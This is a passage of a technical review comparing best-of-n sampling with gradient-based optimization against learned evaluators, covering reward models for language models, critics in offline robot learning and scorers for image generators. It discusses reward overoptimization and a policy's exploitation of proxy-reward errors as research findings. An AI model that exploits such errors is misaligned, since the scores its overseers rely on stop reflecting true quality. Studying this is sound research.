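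A coding experiment also suggests that training does more than reweight answers by score. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, scoring each program by the fraction of unit tests it passed. On problems from CodeContests, the chance that a single program was correct rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance that at least one of 128 programs was correct fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. Exact tilting could not cause this fall, because correct programs have the highest possible score and tilting would make them at least as likely as before on every problem. The trained model had become more confident and less varied, which left some rare correct solutions very unlikely to be sampled. Unit tests are not a learned evaluator, but this mechanism does not depend on where the scores come from.

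Training settings also affect the result of reinforcement learning, which would depend only on the base distribution, the scores and β if every run ended at the tilted distribution. *SimHack* (2026) found that changing the training prompts, the number of samples or the learning rate greatly changed when the same initial policy began to exploit its reward. Policies that exploited the reward more often before training did not always begin large-scale exploitation sooner. Sampling the base model is therefore not enough to predict what reinforcement learning will find. It is much more informative for best-of-n, which selects only from the base model's samples.

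### The 2022 comparison of PPO and best-of-n

Gao and colleagues compared PPO and best-of-n on the same reward models, and their results remain the usual reference point, though the models are old. The policies came from the GPT-3 series, mostly with 1.2 billion parameters, and had first learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations. A 6-billion-parameter gold reward model provided the scores treated as true, and the proxy reward models were smaller. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and measured gold scores in standard deviations. PPO ran without a KL penalty except in one set of experiments.

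One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-10 chose "A sponge" (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48), best-of-100 chose a description of a tornado (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34), and best-of-30,000 chose a pothole (proxy 0.95, gold 0.55). Results for single questions are this erratic, but the gold score averaged over many questions rose and then fell smoothly as the number of answers increased.

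Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d = √KL, the square root of the divergence from the initial policy. The gold score R followed

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)  reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the methods, and β no longer denotes the strength of a KL penalty. The α term describes the initial improvement, and the β term describes how quickly overoptimization cancels it.

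For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is β·exp(α/β − 1). After its peak, best-of-n falls back to the initial policy's level when d has doubled, at four times the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning falls back to that level when d has grown by a factor of e, at about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

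An example could use α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented to reproduce the general pattern.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 25 | needs n of about 200 billion | 1.39 |
| 54.6 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
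| 100 | out of reach | 1.39 |

Best-of-n peaks at n of about 1,400. Reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak, but at almost nine times the divergence. At 6.25 nats best-of-n looks better, and at 25 nats only reinforcement learning is feasible, so which method looks better depends largely on the divergence at which they are compared.

The evidence for the best-of-n formula is unusually good. Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it then predicted new results well up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula by comparing fits, and it is probably wrong near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores of either method.

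Larger proxies gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Repeating 2,000 comparisons four times did not help, but using 8,000 different comparisons clearly did. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. In this test the more capable policy did not exploit the proxy more, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

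PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of improvement or overoptimization. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with log n, while that of PPO without a KL penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At equal divergence, PPO therefore looks slower both to improve and to overoptimize.

The methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, as one would expect if PPO came fairly close to tilting, which returns the same answers as best-of-n at any given score. At first, though, PPO needed a higher proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so more of its early proxy gain was error. Later its gold score peaked above that of best-of-n, so neither method was safer at every score. The curves also compare average scores, and two policies with the same average can differ in how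 many extreme answers they give.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy score at a given divergence, as expected in theory, but the gold score stayed the same, so the additional proxy score was error. The penalty only made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update slowed the growth of the divergence and seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, for reasons they could not explain.

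### Later tests with trained policies

Overoptimization also occurs when developers train a policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) solves the tilting formula for the score, giving U(x) = β log(π(x)/p(x)) plus a constant. It substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The policy's probabilities replace the evaluator's scores, and training requires no new samples.

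Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and the related methods IPO and SLiC on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths each, and GPT-4 judged their summaries against those in the dataset. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Many runs with a weak penalty peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Overoptimization was worst in the smallest models, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or none.

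Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the shape of such a curve is weak evidence about which method produced it. Rafailov and colleagues' results still show that a policy can overoptimize without searching for high scores from a separate evaluator. Training on a fixed set of pairs does little to constrain the probabilities of the many answers outside the set, and the policy can shift probability to those.

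Newer reward models still show the pattern under best-of-n. *APLOT* (2025) used several of them to choose among answers to 300 prompts unlike their training data, and a 27-billion-parameter reward model gave the chosen answers their gold scores. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the answers, the gold scores for several standard reward models stopped rising or fell once the divergence passed 2 nats, which corresponds to n of about 19. The gold scores for the paper's proposed reward model kept rising over the whole range.

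*GRAM-R²* (2025) ran best-of-n and PPO on the same set of reward models, and the two methods behaved similarly. With the standard reward models, the score from a separate oracle model began to fall early in PPO training while the proxy score kept rising. This supports the older finding with newer models, but similarly shaped curves are weaker evidence than Gao and colleagues' comparison of gold scores at the same proxy score.

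### How much the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain in true value grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the maximum divergence in nats.

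Their model treats the true values of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy that moves K nats from the base distribution can gain at most σ√(2K), the same ceiling as for proxy scores. The data imposes a second ceiling, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all answers is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover about 2pM relevant answers on average. Even a policy that always found the best of these could gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)).

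The most useful divergence is therefore about log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, that is 8.0 nats, roughly the divergence of best-of-8,100. Diverging further cannot raise the ceiling and risks overoptimization. The proof covers any policy that learns only from the comparisons, however developers train it. But it assumes that the values of different answers are independent, while real reward models generalize from one answer to similar ones. Nobody knows p for a real task, so the formula also does not give developers a usable limit.

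Aouad and colleagues tested how the gain depends on M. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on these labels. A Qwen model generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They then found the highest average gold score each method could reach with the best setting of n or of the tilting strength. They fitted curves of the form a + b·f(M) to these peaks and compared the share of variance each curve explained.

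| Proxy size (parameters) | Method | Variance explained by √log M |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Best-of-n | 99.2% |
| 0.6 billion | Tilting | 99.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Best-of-n | 98.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Tilting | 98.9% |
| 4 billion | Best-of-n | 97.2% |
| 4 billion | Tilting | 97.0% |

For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0% of the variance under best-of-n, so that test does not distinguish it from √log M. For the larger proxies, √log M fitted significantly better. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse in every case. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels. Gains that depend on log M grow slowly. In the theoretical model, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises √log M by only 40%.

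The close agreement between best-of-n and tilting supports the rule only for reweighting a fixed set of samples. Aouad and colleagues reweighted the same 8,192 answers that best-of-n chose from, rather than training a policy to produce the tilted distribution. Neither method could return an answer outside that pool, and tilting could multiply an answer's probability by at most 8,192. At equal scores, the two had to return the same mix of answers. The experiment therefore does not test a policy that changes over many updates and begins to write its own answers.

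## Choosing actions with a learned critic by gradient or by sampling

Robotics researchers use both gradients and best-of-n selection against critics, often on the same tasks. Unlike a fixed reward model, a critic usually keeps learning while the policy trains against it, so how the policy chooses actions can also change the critic's errors.

Most comparisons of the two methods come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed log of states, actions and rewards. Unlike an online agent, it cannot try an action during training and find that the reward is lower than its critic predicted, so the critic's overestimates can persist.

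### Two ways to turn a critic into actions

The *deterministic policy gradient* trains an actor, a network that outputs one action μ(s) for each state s. By the chain rule, the actor's weights θ affect the critic's score as follows:

∇_θ Q(s, μ(s)) = ∇_θ μ(s) · ∇_a Q(s, a), with the last slope evaluated at a = μ(s).

The slope ∇_a Q gives the change in the action that would raise the score fastest, and multiplying by ∇_θ μ converts it into a change in the weights. For example, suppose the actor is μ(s) = θs, with θ = 0.5 and s = 2, so it outputs 1. If the critic is Q = −(a − 3)², its slope at 1 is 4. The action rises by 2 for each unit of θ, so the product is 8. An update with a step size of 0.01 raises θ to 0.58 and the action to 1.16. Further updates move the action toward 3, even if the log contains no action above 1. This is the pathwise derivative from the first section, with a critic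 as the evaluator.

The sampling alternative starts with behavior cloning, which trains a network to imitate the logged actions. In each state, the agent draws N actions from this cloned policy and takes the one with the highest score:

π(s) = the action with the highest Q(s, a) among a₁, …, a_N.

This is best-of-n with the cloned policy as the base distribution. BCQ, EMaQ, SfBC and IDQL are well-known methods of this type. They differ mainly in how they imitate the log and train the critic. BCQ also lets a small network adjust each sampled action within narrow limits. SfBC and IDQL imitate the log with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action step by step and can reproduce several distinct ways of doing the same task.

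At each decision, best-of-N sampling multiplies an action's probability by at most N. But a robot makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and these factors multiply together. Suppose an outcome requires a sequence of 20 particular actions, each of which the cloned policy chooses 10% of the time. The cloned policy would produce it once in 10^20 attempts. If the critic always ranks the required action first, best-of-64 completes the sequence in 98% of attempts. Sampling can therefore combine parts of mediocre solutions into a good one. It can also reach situations that are not in the log, where neither the critic nor the cloned policy is reliable.

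### How selected errors return to the critic

The critic's training target, r + γQ(s′, a′), requires a next action a′, which can be the actor's output or the best of N samples. Either choice favors actions that the critic overrates, and their inflated scores then enter the target for the previous action.

To see how much this can matter, suppose that all the candidate actions in a state are equally good, and that the critic's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest-scoring candidate then has an average error of b = 0.1m, where m is the average maximum of N standard normal draws. If the same thing happens at every step, the long-run overestimate B satisfies

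B = γ(B + b), so B = bγ/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, training multiplies the selected error by 99.

| N | Average error of the chosen action | Long-run overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 15 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 25 |

If the robot earns a reward of 1 at every step, the correct value is 100, so best-of-10 inflates it by about 15%. Gradient ascent has no equivalent of N to limit the error. If the actor finds an action overrated by 1 in every state, the overestimate is 99.

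The critic overestimates some actions more than others, so it comes to assign higher values to actions that lead to states where overrated actions are available. An overestimate that was the same for every action would be harmless, because it would not change their ranking.

N therefore controls how cautious the method is, both when the agent acts and when the critic learns. At N = 1, training the critic only evaluates the cloned policy, and selection adds no error. As N grows, the target approaches the score of the highest-scoring action that the cloned policy can produce, including any error in that score. EMaQ includes this control in training by using the expected best-of-N score as the target.

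Implicit Q-learning (IQL) breaks the loop by training the critic only on logged actions. It learns a state value V(s), penalizing underestimates more than overestimates so that V(s) is near the highest score among the actions logged in that state. If two equally common actions score 0 and 10, an ordinary average gives V = 5, while a penalty nine times as heavy on underestimates gives V = 9. The critic's training target is then r + γV(s′). The policy's choices do not affect this critic, so any errors they exploit do not feed back into it.

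### The same critic, used in three ways

This separation makes a fairly clean comparison possible. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, first trained critics without involving any policy, then derived policies from the same critics in three ways. The gradient method, DDPG+BC, maximized

Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where a is the logged action and the second term rewards imitation. The sampling method was SfBC with N = 1, 16 or 64. The third method, weighted cloning, imitated the logged actions but gave more weight to those with higher scores.

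Park and colleagues tested two types of critic in each of eight environments, and varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. This took 15,488 training runs. The table shows some of the results with IQL critics. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Weighted cloning | Gradient with cloning penalty | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, running (exorl-walker) | 99 | 191 | 140 |
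| Cheetah, running (exorl-cheetah) | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one goal (antmaze-large) | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm controlled from camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The gradient method had a higher average score than sampling in 13 of the 16 pairings of environment and critic, tied in two and lost in one (antmaze-large with IQL). But Park and colleagues tuned α or N separately for every combination of data amounts, based on how well the resulting policy performed in the simulator. The scores therefore show what each method can achieve when someone can test many settings, and are less informative about a setting chosen in advance.

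Park and colleagues' explanations mostly concern weighted cloning. Its output always lies between logged actions, while an actor can follow the critic's gradient beyond them. Large weights also let a few examples dominate training, since an action with weight e^10 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e^2. In a test with little data, this caused severe overfitting. And because every weight is positive, a flexible network can memorize all the logged actions, including the bad ones.

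Only the first explanation applies to sampling, which also cannot choose actions far from those its cloned policy produces. This restriction probably matters most on tasks such as exorl-walker, where the logged data came from policies that explored without trying to run, so good running actions may be too rare to appear among 64 samples.

Antmaze-large has rare rewards and long routes, which make the critic hard to train. It was the only environment where the choice of critic usually mattered more than how the policy used it. With the other critic, all three methods scored 0. A poorly trained critic may still rank a few plausible actions correctly even if its gradients are unreliable, which would explain why sampling did better. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

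The cloning penalty in this experiment limited how far the actor moved, but did not correct its direction. Park and colleagues fixed the standard deviation of the actor's distribution at 1, so log π(a|s) equals −½‖a − μ(s)‖² plus a constant. Averaging over the logged actions in a state and setting the derivative to zero gives

μ(s) = ā + ∇_a Q/α,

where ā is the average logged action. If the critic's slope is 2 and α = 10, the actor moves 0.2 away from the average. It still moves straight along the critic's slope, which in the earlier two-direction example added far more error than sampling did for the same gain in score. The gradient method's success here suggests that a short step often gains enough true value to outweigh this.

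The sampling method was also at a disadvantage because its cloned policy was a single normal distribution, rather than the diffusion model of the original SfBC. If half of the logged actions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a normal distribution fitted to them is centered on steering straight at it.

### A single gradient step while the robot acts

Park and colleagues also found that unfamiliar states often hurt policies' performance more than poor learning of the logged states did. When policies continued training with new experience, their actions in many environments moved closer to an expert's in the states they reached themselves, while their accuracy on logged states stayed flat.

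An actor that has learned to follow the critic in logged states may fail to do so in a new one, but the critic can still supply a slope there. Park and colleagues therefore added one line to the code that runs the policy:

a ← a + β∇_a Q(s, a).

The policy proposes an action, and the formula shifts it one step along the frozen critic's gradient with respect to that action, where β sets the step size. The method beat both the original IQL policy and best-of-N sampling on many of the eight tasks tested. A variant that continued to update the actor's weights on newly visited states, with a KL penalty, also did well.

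This approach depends on the critic being more reliable than the actor in unfamiliar states. The experiments show that it often was in these simulators. They also give a practical reason to use the gradient at test time, since a cloned policy may offer no good candidates in a state the log does not cover.

### Using the gradient to reach the tilted distribution

Many recent robot policies are flow models, which resemble diffusion models and typically generate an action in about ten steps. They are hard to train with the deterministic policy gradient because the critic's gradient has to pass back through every step, and the repeated multiplication can make training unstable.

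*Q-Learning with Adjoint Matching* (QAM; Li and Levine, 2026) avoids this by using two flow policies. The first only imitates the logged data. The second generates an action, and QAM computes the critic's gradient at that action. QAM then passes the gradient back through the steps of the first policy, which does not depend on the critic. This gives a target for every step, and the second policy learns to match these targets.

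If training converges fully, the policy becomes

π(a|s) ∝ π_clone(a|s) · exp(τQ(s, a)),

where τ sets the strength of the optimization. This is exponential tilting of the cloned policy. At any given score, it returns the same mix of actions as best-of-N sampling from that policy with the same critic. A method can therefore follow the critic's slope during training and still have an ideal result that depends only on its scores.

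Li and Levine compared QAM with other methods on 50 simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark of robot locomotion and manipulation. QAM scored 44, while a version of weighted cloning that ideally gives the same result but doesn't use the critic's gradient scored 8. IFQL, a flow-model version of IDQL that picks the action the critic rates highest from several samples, scored 34.

Methods that used the gradient did not always score higher than sampling. One method that passed the gradient back through all the flow steps scored 11, while another, with a more careful objective, scored 35. A much simpler actor, with a single normal distribution and a penalty on distance from the logged actions, scored 40. Sampling had the highest score on both humanoid maze domains, with 86 on the medium maze against 67 for QAM.

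QAM's own actions enter the critic's target, so the method needs protection against feedback. Li and Levine trained ten critics and usually computed the target using the critics' average minus half their standard deviation. If the ten critics average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the target uses 9. This pessimism lowers scores where the critics disagree, but it cannot detect an error they all share.

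Tilting cannot produce an action to which the cloned policy gives no probability, so Li and Levine also tried relaxing this restriction. In one variant, a small network adds a bounded correction to each action. This raised the overall score only slightly, from 44 to 46, but the effect varied by domain. The score rose from 0 to 39 on a large button puzzle and fell from 18 to 3 or less on the largest ant maze.

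They call relying on the critic's slope a "double-edged sword" because a critic with erratic slopes can destabilize training, so their method limits the size of each gradient.

### Moving sampled actions beyond the data

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow*, combine sampling and gradient ascent in one method, VGF. It draws a few actions from a cloned policy, usually five, and moves them uphill for a few steps. It then chooses the action with the highest score. Each action a_i moves according to

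a_i ← a_i + (ε/N) Σ_j k(a_j, a_i) ∇Q(s, a_j),

where ε is the step size and k is close to 1 for nearby actions and close to 0 for distant ones. Averaging the slopes of nearby actions can reduce the influence of a narrow spike of error, though five actions allow little averaging.

VGF has no explicit penalty for leaving the data. Instead, the number and size of its steps limit how far an action can move. If the critic's slope never exceeds c, then L steps with step size ε move an action at most Lεc. Xu and colleagues prove a related bound for the distribution of actions as a whole. The limit is looser where the critic is steep, so an error that doubles the slope can let the same number of steps move the action twice as far.

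In a toy problem, actions were points on a plane, the true reward had two peaks, and the logged actions all came from regions of low reward. Best-of-20 improved on the logged actions but stayed within the region they covered. Errors in the learned reward led a gradient-trained policy to poor actions, even though it had a penalty for leaving the data that Xu and colleagues had carefully tuned. VGF, with three starting points and five steps, reached areas of high true reward. Leaving the data helped VGF and hurt the gradient-trained policy, but one hand-built case does not show how often each outcome occurs.

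A theorem in the same paper shows that VGF's actions can leave the support of the cloned policy. For a finite set of samples this is almost immediate, since nearly any movement produces an action outside the set. For continuous distributions, the proof assumes that the actions are normally distributed before and after the step. Whether a real policy leaves the support depends on the critic. Actions near the edge of the data move outward if the score rises toward the edge and inward if it peaks in the middle. The theorem does not establish that the new actions are better.

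The number of steps can be changed without retraining. With zero steps, VGF becomes best-of-N sampling from the cloned policy, using a critic that learned from gradient-adjusted actions. Xu and colleagues found that the best number of steps varied by dataset. More steps helped when the critic generalized well beyond the logged data and the logged behavior was poor. When the critic had large errors outside that data, fewer steps worked better, and even zero steps could improve on the cloned policy.

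On OGBench, VGF succeeded on 70% of attempts to rearrange two cubes, compared with 15% for IDQL, which uses sampling, and 29% for an earlier gradient-based flow method. On the largest ant maze, VGF succeeded on 3% of attempts, while a simple actor with a distance penalty succeeded on 26%. The methods also trained their critics differently, so these differences can't be attributed to action selection alone.

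Xu and colleagues applied the same idea to a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They represented a complete answer as vectors, moved those vectors along a reward model's gradient, and converted the result back into words. They used GPT-4 to compare the model's answers with reference summaries on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts, and with people's preferred answers on a dialogue dataset from Anthropic.

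| Method | Win rate on TL;DR | Win rate on dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| PPO | 57.3% | 45.5% |
| Best-of-n | 58.3% | 49.0% |
| DPO | 61.2% | 51.5% |
| VGF | 68.1% | 59.0% |

VGF optimized a reward model other than GPT-4, so the gain is not just error in that reward model's scores. But a win rate cannot show whether VGF reached a higher proxy score or produced better answers at the same score. SEA, the earlier gradient method for text, made answers worse than the untouched model's, so the details of the method matter.

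### Lowering the critic's score where the policy acts

QAM passes the critic's gradient back through every step of a flow policy. In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) found that they could replace this with a much simpler calculation, which multiplies the gradient at the final action by a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how far along the flow a step is. Each update took about 50% longer with QAM's exact calculation than with their method, SQAM.

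The simplification alone failed on some of the hardest manipulation tasks. Dong and colleagues suspected that the policy had become more exposed to errors in the critic, because every step now used the critic's slope directly. They added a *value penalty* to the critic's training loss:

c · (Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_log)).

This pushes down the score of the action that the current policy chooses and pushes up the score of the logged action. Its effect is easiest to see in a critic that can set the score of each action independently. Let p(a) be the action's frequency in the log, π(a) its probability under the policy, and y(a) its ordinary training target. For each action, training minimizes

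p(a)(Q(a) − y(a))² + c(π(a) − p(a))Q(a).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = y(a) − (c/2)(π(a)/p(a) − 1).

Dong and colleagues set c = 0.3 in nearly all domains. At that setting, an action loses 1.35 points if the policy chooses it ten times as often as it appears in the log, and keeps its score if the two frequencies are equal. Best-of-N limits the ratio π(a)/p(a) to N. An actor has no such limit, so the penalty grows as the policy concentrates on actions that are rare in the log.

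A neural network cannot set every score independently, because changing one score also affects those of similar actions. Dong and colleagues point out that for nearby actions,

Q(s, a_policy) − Q(s, a_log) ≈ ∇_a Q · (a_policy − a_log).

The penalty therefore also flattens the slope in the direction the policy has moved away from the log, which is the slope the next policy update would follow.

The improvement was large on two tasks in which a simulated arm rearranges cubes. The penalty raised SQAM's success rate by 48.5 percentage points with three cubes and by 78 points with four. It raised TRQAM's, which uses the exact calculation, by only 18 and 23 points. This supports the idea that the simplified method is more vulnerable to the critic's errors.

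Dong and colleagues tried other remedies on the same two domains. Neither training the critic only on logged actions, as IQL does, nor penalizing the distance between the policy's actions and logged ones helped much. Penalizing the size of the critic's slope at the policy's action did help. The successful remedies changed the critic at the actions the policy chose. However, the value penalty lowered performance with two cubes, so they turned it off in that domain.

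The full comparison again covered 50 OGBench tasks. The table gives success rates in percent after offline training.

| Domain | IFQL (sampling) | QAM | TRQAM | SQAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid in a medium maze | 93 | 64 | 84 | 94 |
| Humanoid in a large maze | 30 | 4 | 36 | 54 |
| Two cubes | 9 | 71 | 81 | 58 |
| Four cubes | 6 | 18 | 19 | 54 |
| Large button puzzle | 42 | 1 | 99 | 85 |
| All 50 tasks | 35 | 35 | 68 | 75 |

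QAM scored 44 in its own paper, which used some different datasets, but here it only tied with sampling. TRQAM adds a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the cloned policy and adjusts the strength of the optimization to stay within it. The difference between 35 and 68 suggests that controlling this divergence mattered at least as much as having access to the gradient.

IFQL and SQAM differ in how they train their critics as well as in how they choose actions, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly measure sampling against gradients. IFQL draws N actions from a cloned flow policy and takes the one with the highest score. Its critic learns only from logged actions, while SQAM's critic learns from targets that include the policy's own actions. A cleaner test would give both methods the same critic, as Park and colleagues did.

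SQAM also improved a large pretrained policy on a real two-armed robot. The policy had learned from human demonstrations, and SQAM trained it further on logged data and new attempts. It chose 16 consecutive positions for each of 54 joints at once, or 864 numbers. In 30 trials per task, successes rose from 15 to 25 for flipping a plastic bag, from 7 to 15 for placing a straw in a cup, and from 4 to 13 for putting fruit in a pot and closing the lid.

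A competing method, EXPO-FT, succeeded 15, 0 and 3 times after the same stages of training. It kept the pretrained policy frozen, learned small corrections to the policy's actions, and executed the best of six candidates by the critic's score. The critic's training target also used the highest-scoring candidate. Dong and colleagues left out the human corrections in the original EXPO-FT recipe, so the result is weak evidence against the full method. It is also weak evidence about pure sampling, since EXPO-FT trains its learned corrections to raise the critic's score.

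### Why restrained gradients often perform better

Gradient methods can exploit an evaluator's errors more than sampling does at the same evaluator score, yet still reach a higher true value with each method at its best setting. For example, suppose the logged actions are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the true value is V = −(a − 1)². The best action is 1, which is five standard deviations from the mean.

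If the critic has the right shape but puts the peak at 1.3, best-of-64 chooses an action of about 0.47 on average, with an average true value of −0.29. Gradient ascent to the critic's peak gives a true value of −0.09. If the critic instead puts the peak at 3, best-of-64 chooses the same actions, because the critic still scores the largest sampled action highest. Full gradient ascent now gives −4, much worse than the −1 of the average logged action. A gradient method that stops at 1 reaches the maximum true value of 0 with either critic.

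In this example, the data mainly limit sampling, while the critic's accuracy and the choice of stopping point mainly limit gradient ascent. Developers who can try several stopping points in a simulator can find a good one even when the critic is badly wrong. The benchmark results depend on this kind of tuning. Li and Levine, and Dong and colleagues, chose settings on two tasks per domain, using random seeds not used for the final results, and then tested all five tasks. This guards against lucky runs, but it still relies on measurements of true performance.

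Without such measurements, a developer would not know whether the critic's peak was at 1.3 or 3. Sampling would then be the safer choice in the example, because its result hardly depends on where the peak is. A developer using VGF would likewise have to choose between zero steps and several without knowing how accurate the critic is outside the log.

The benchmark scores also measure how often a policy succeeds, not how much it exploits its critic's errors. A policy can succeed more often than another even if its critic overrates its actions by more. Garrabrant's test would compare the true returns of actions with equal critic scores. The results above do not include that comparison, so they do not contradict the earlier finding that following an input gradient can add more error per point of score.

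Differences between implementations are another reason for caution. IDQL and its flow-model counterpart, IFQL, both sample several actions from a cloned policy and choose the one with the highest score. On the medium humanoid maze, IDQL succeeded 1% of the time in Xu and colleagues' comparison, while IFQL succeeded 93% of the time in Dong and colleagues' comparison. Since two sampling methods can differ by 92 points, a 40-point gap between a sampling method and a gradient method could have many causes besides the gradient.

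## Image generation, design and planning against learned scorers

A text-to-image model turns a prompt and a block of random noise into a picture. Most are diffusion or flow models, which remove the noise over a few dozen steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise z determines the image M(z) for a given prompt, so we can look for better images by searching over z.

Several learned evaluators score generated images. An aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find an image, regardless of the prompt. CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are trained on people's preferences between images, much like reward models for text.

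### Following the gradient through an image generator

DRaFT and AlignProp backpropagate the score's gradient from the image to the generator's weights to maximize the average score over random starting noise, E[U(M(z))]. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023), the DRaFT paper, reports that a fine-tuned model lost variety and collapsed to a certain high-scoring image. According to *Text2Stereo* (2025), AlignProp stops the gradient at a randomly chosen denoising step because passing it back through every step also causes collapse.

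The DRaFT paper attributes such collapses to deficiencies in the reward model. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves instead that they follow from maximizing the expected score. If one image scores higher than all others, a generator that always returns it has the highest possible average score, even if the evaluator never makes a mistake. Lost variety is therefore weak evidence of evaluator error. Judgments from people, or from a second evaluator not used in the optimization, are better evidence.

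*Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) fine-tuned generators on one reward and tested them on others. Both AlignProp and DDPO, a policy gradient method that uses only the scores, relied on early stopping to prevent overoptimization. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) came closer to Garrabrant's test by training generators with several fine-tuning methods until their aesthetic scores approached 6.0, then comparing them on other measures. The paper's own method came first or second on every measure. This design is the right one for comparing gradients with best-of-n, but all the methods the paper compared change the generator's weights.

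*Direct noise optimization* keeps the generator's weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise to raise the score, z ← z + η∇U(M(z)). In *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024) proved that with a small enough step size, the average score never falls from one step to the next. They also found that some optimized images scored well but were not ones the generator would normally produce, so they added a penalty for improbable noise.

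Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, made the method much faster by using generators that produce an image in one step. An earlier noise optimizer took 20 minutes per image, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds. It makes 50 gradient steps on a weighted sum of four evaluators and keeps the highest-scoring image along the way. It also adds the term

(d − 1) log‖z‖ − ½‖z‖²,

where d is the number of values in z. The term is largest when the noise has length √(d − 1), which is about the length of a random draw. For SD-Turbo, one of the generators, d is 16,384 and the length is 128.

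This term controls only the length of the noise vector. A block of 16,384 ones also has length 128, but no random draw would look like it. *MIRA* (2025) raises a related problem where the noise can stay close to its usual distribution while the image moves far from what the generator would normally make.

Limiting how far the whole distribution of noise can shift also limits how far the distribution of images can shift. In *Noise Hypernetworks* (2025), a small network learns to add a correction f(z) to each draw of noise z. If the correction varies slowly with z, the KL divergence between the corrected and original noise is approximately the average of ½‖f(z)‖². The KL divergence between the resulting image distributions cannot be larger, because passing two distributions through the same function never increases the divergence between them.

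For example, if the network adds the same vector of length 3 to every draw, the noise distribution moves by 4.5 nats, the same as with best-of-244, although the vector is only about 2% as long as the noise. If the score is linear in the noise and the vector points along its gradient, the average score rises by 3 standard deviations, compared with about 2.8 for best-of-244. As with the linear generator in the earlier comparison, the gradient adds no more error than selection for the same gain in score, but this may not hold for real generators because they are nonlinear.

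### Ranking many images

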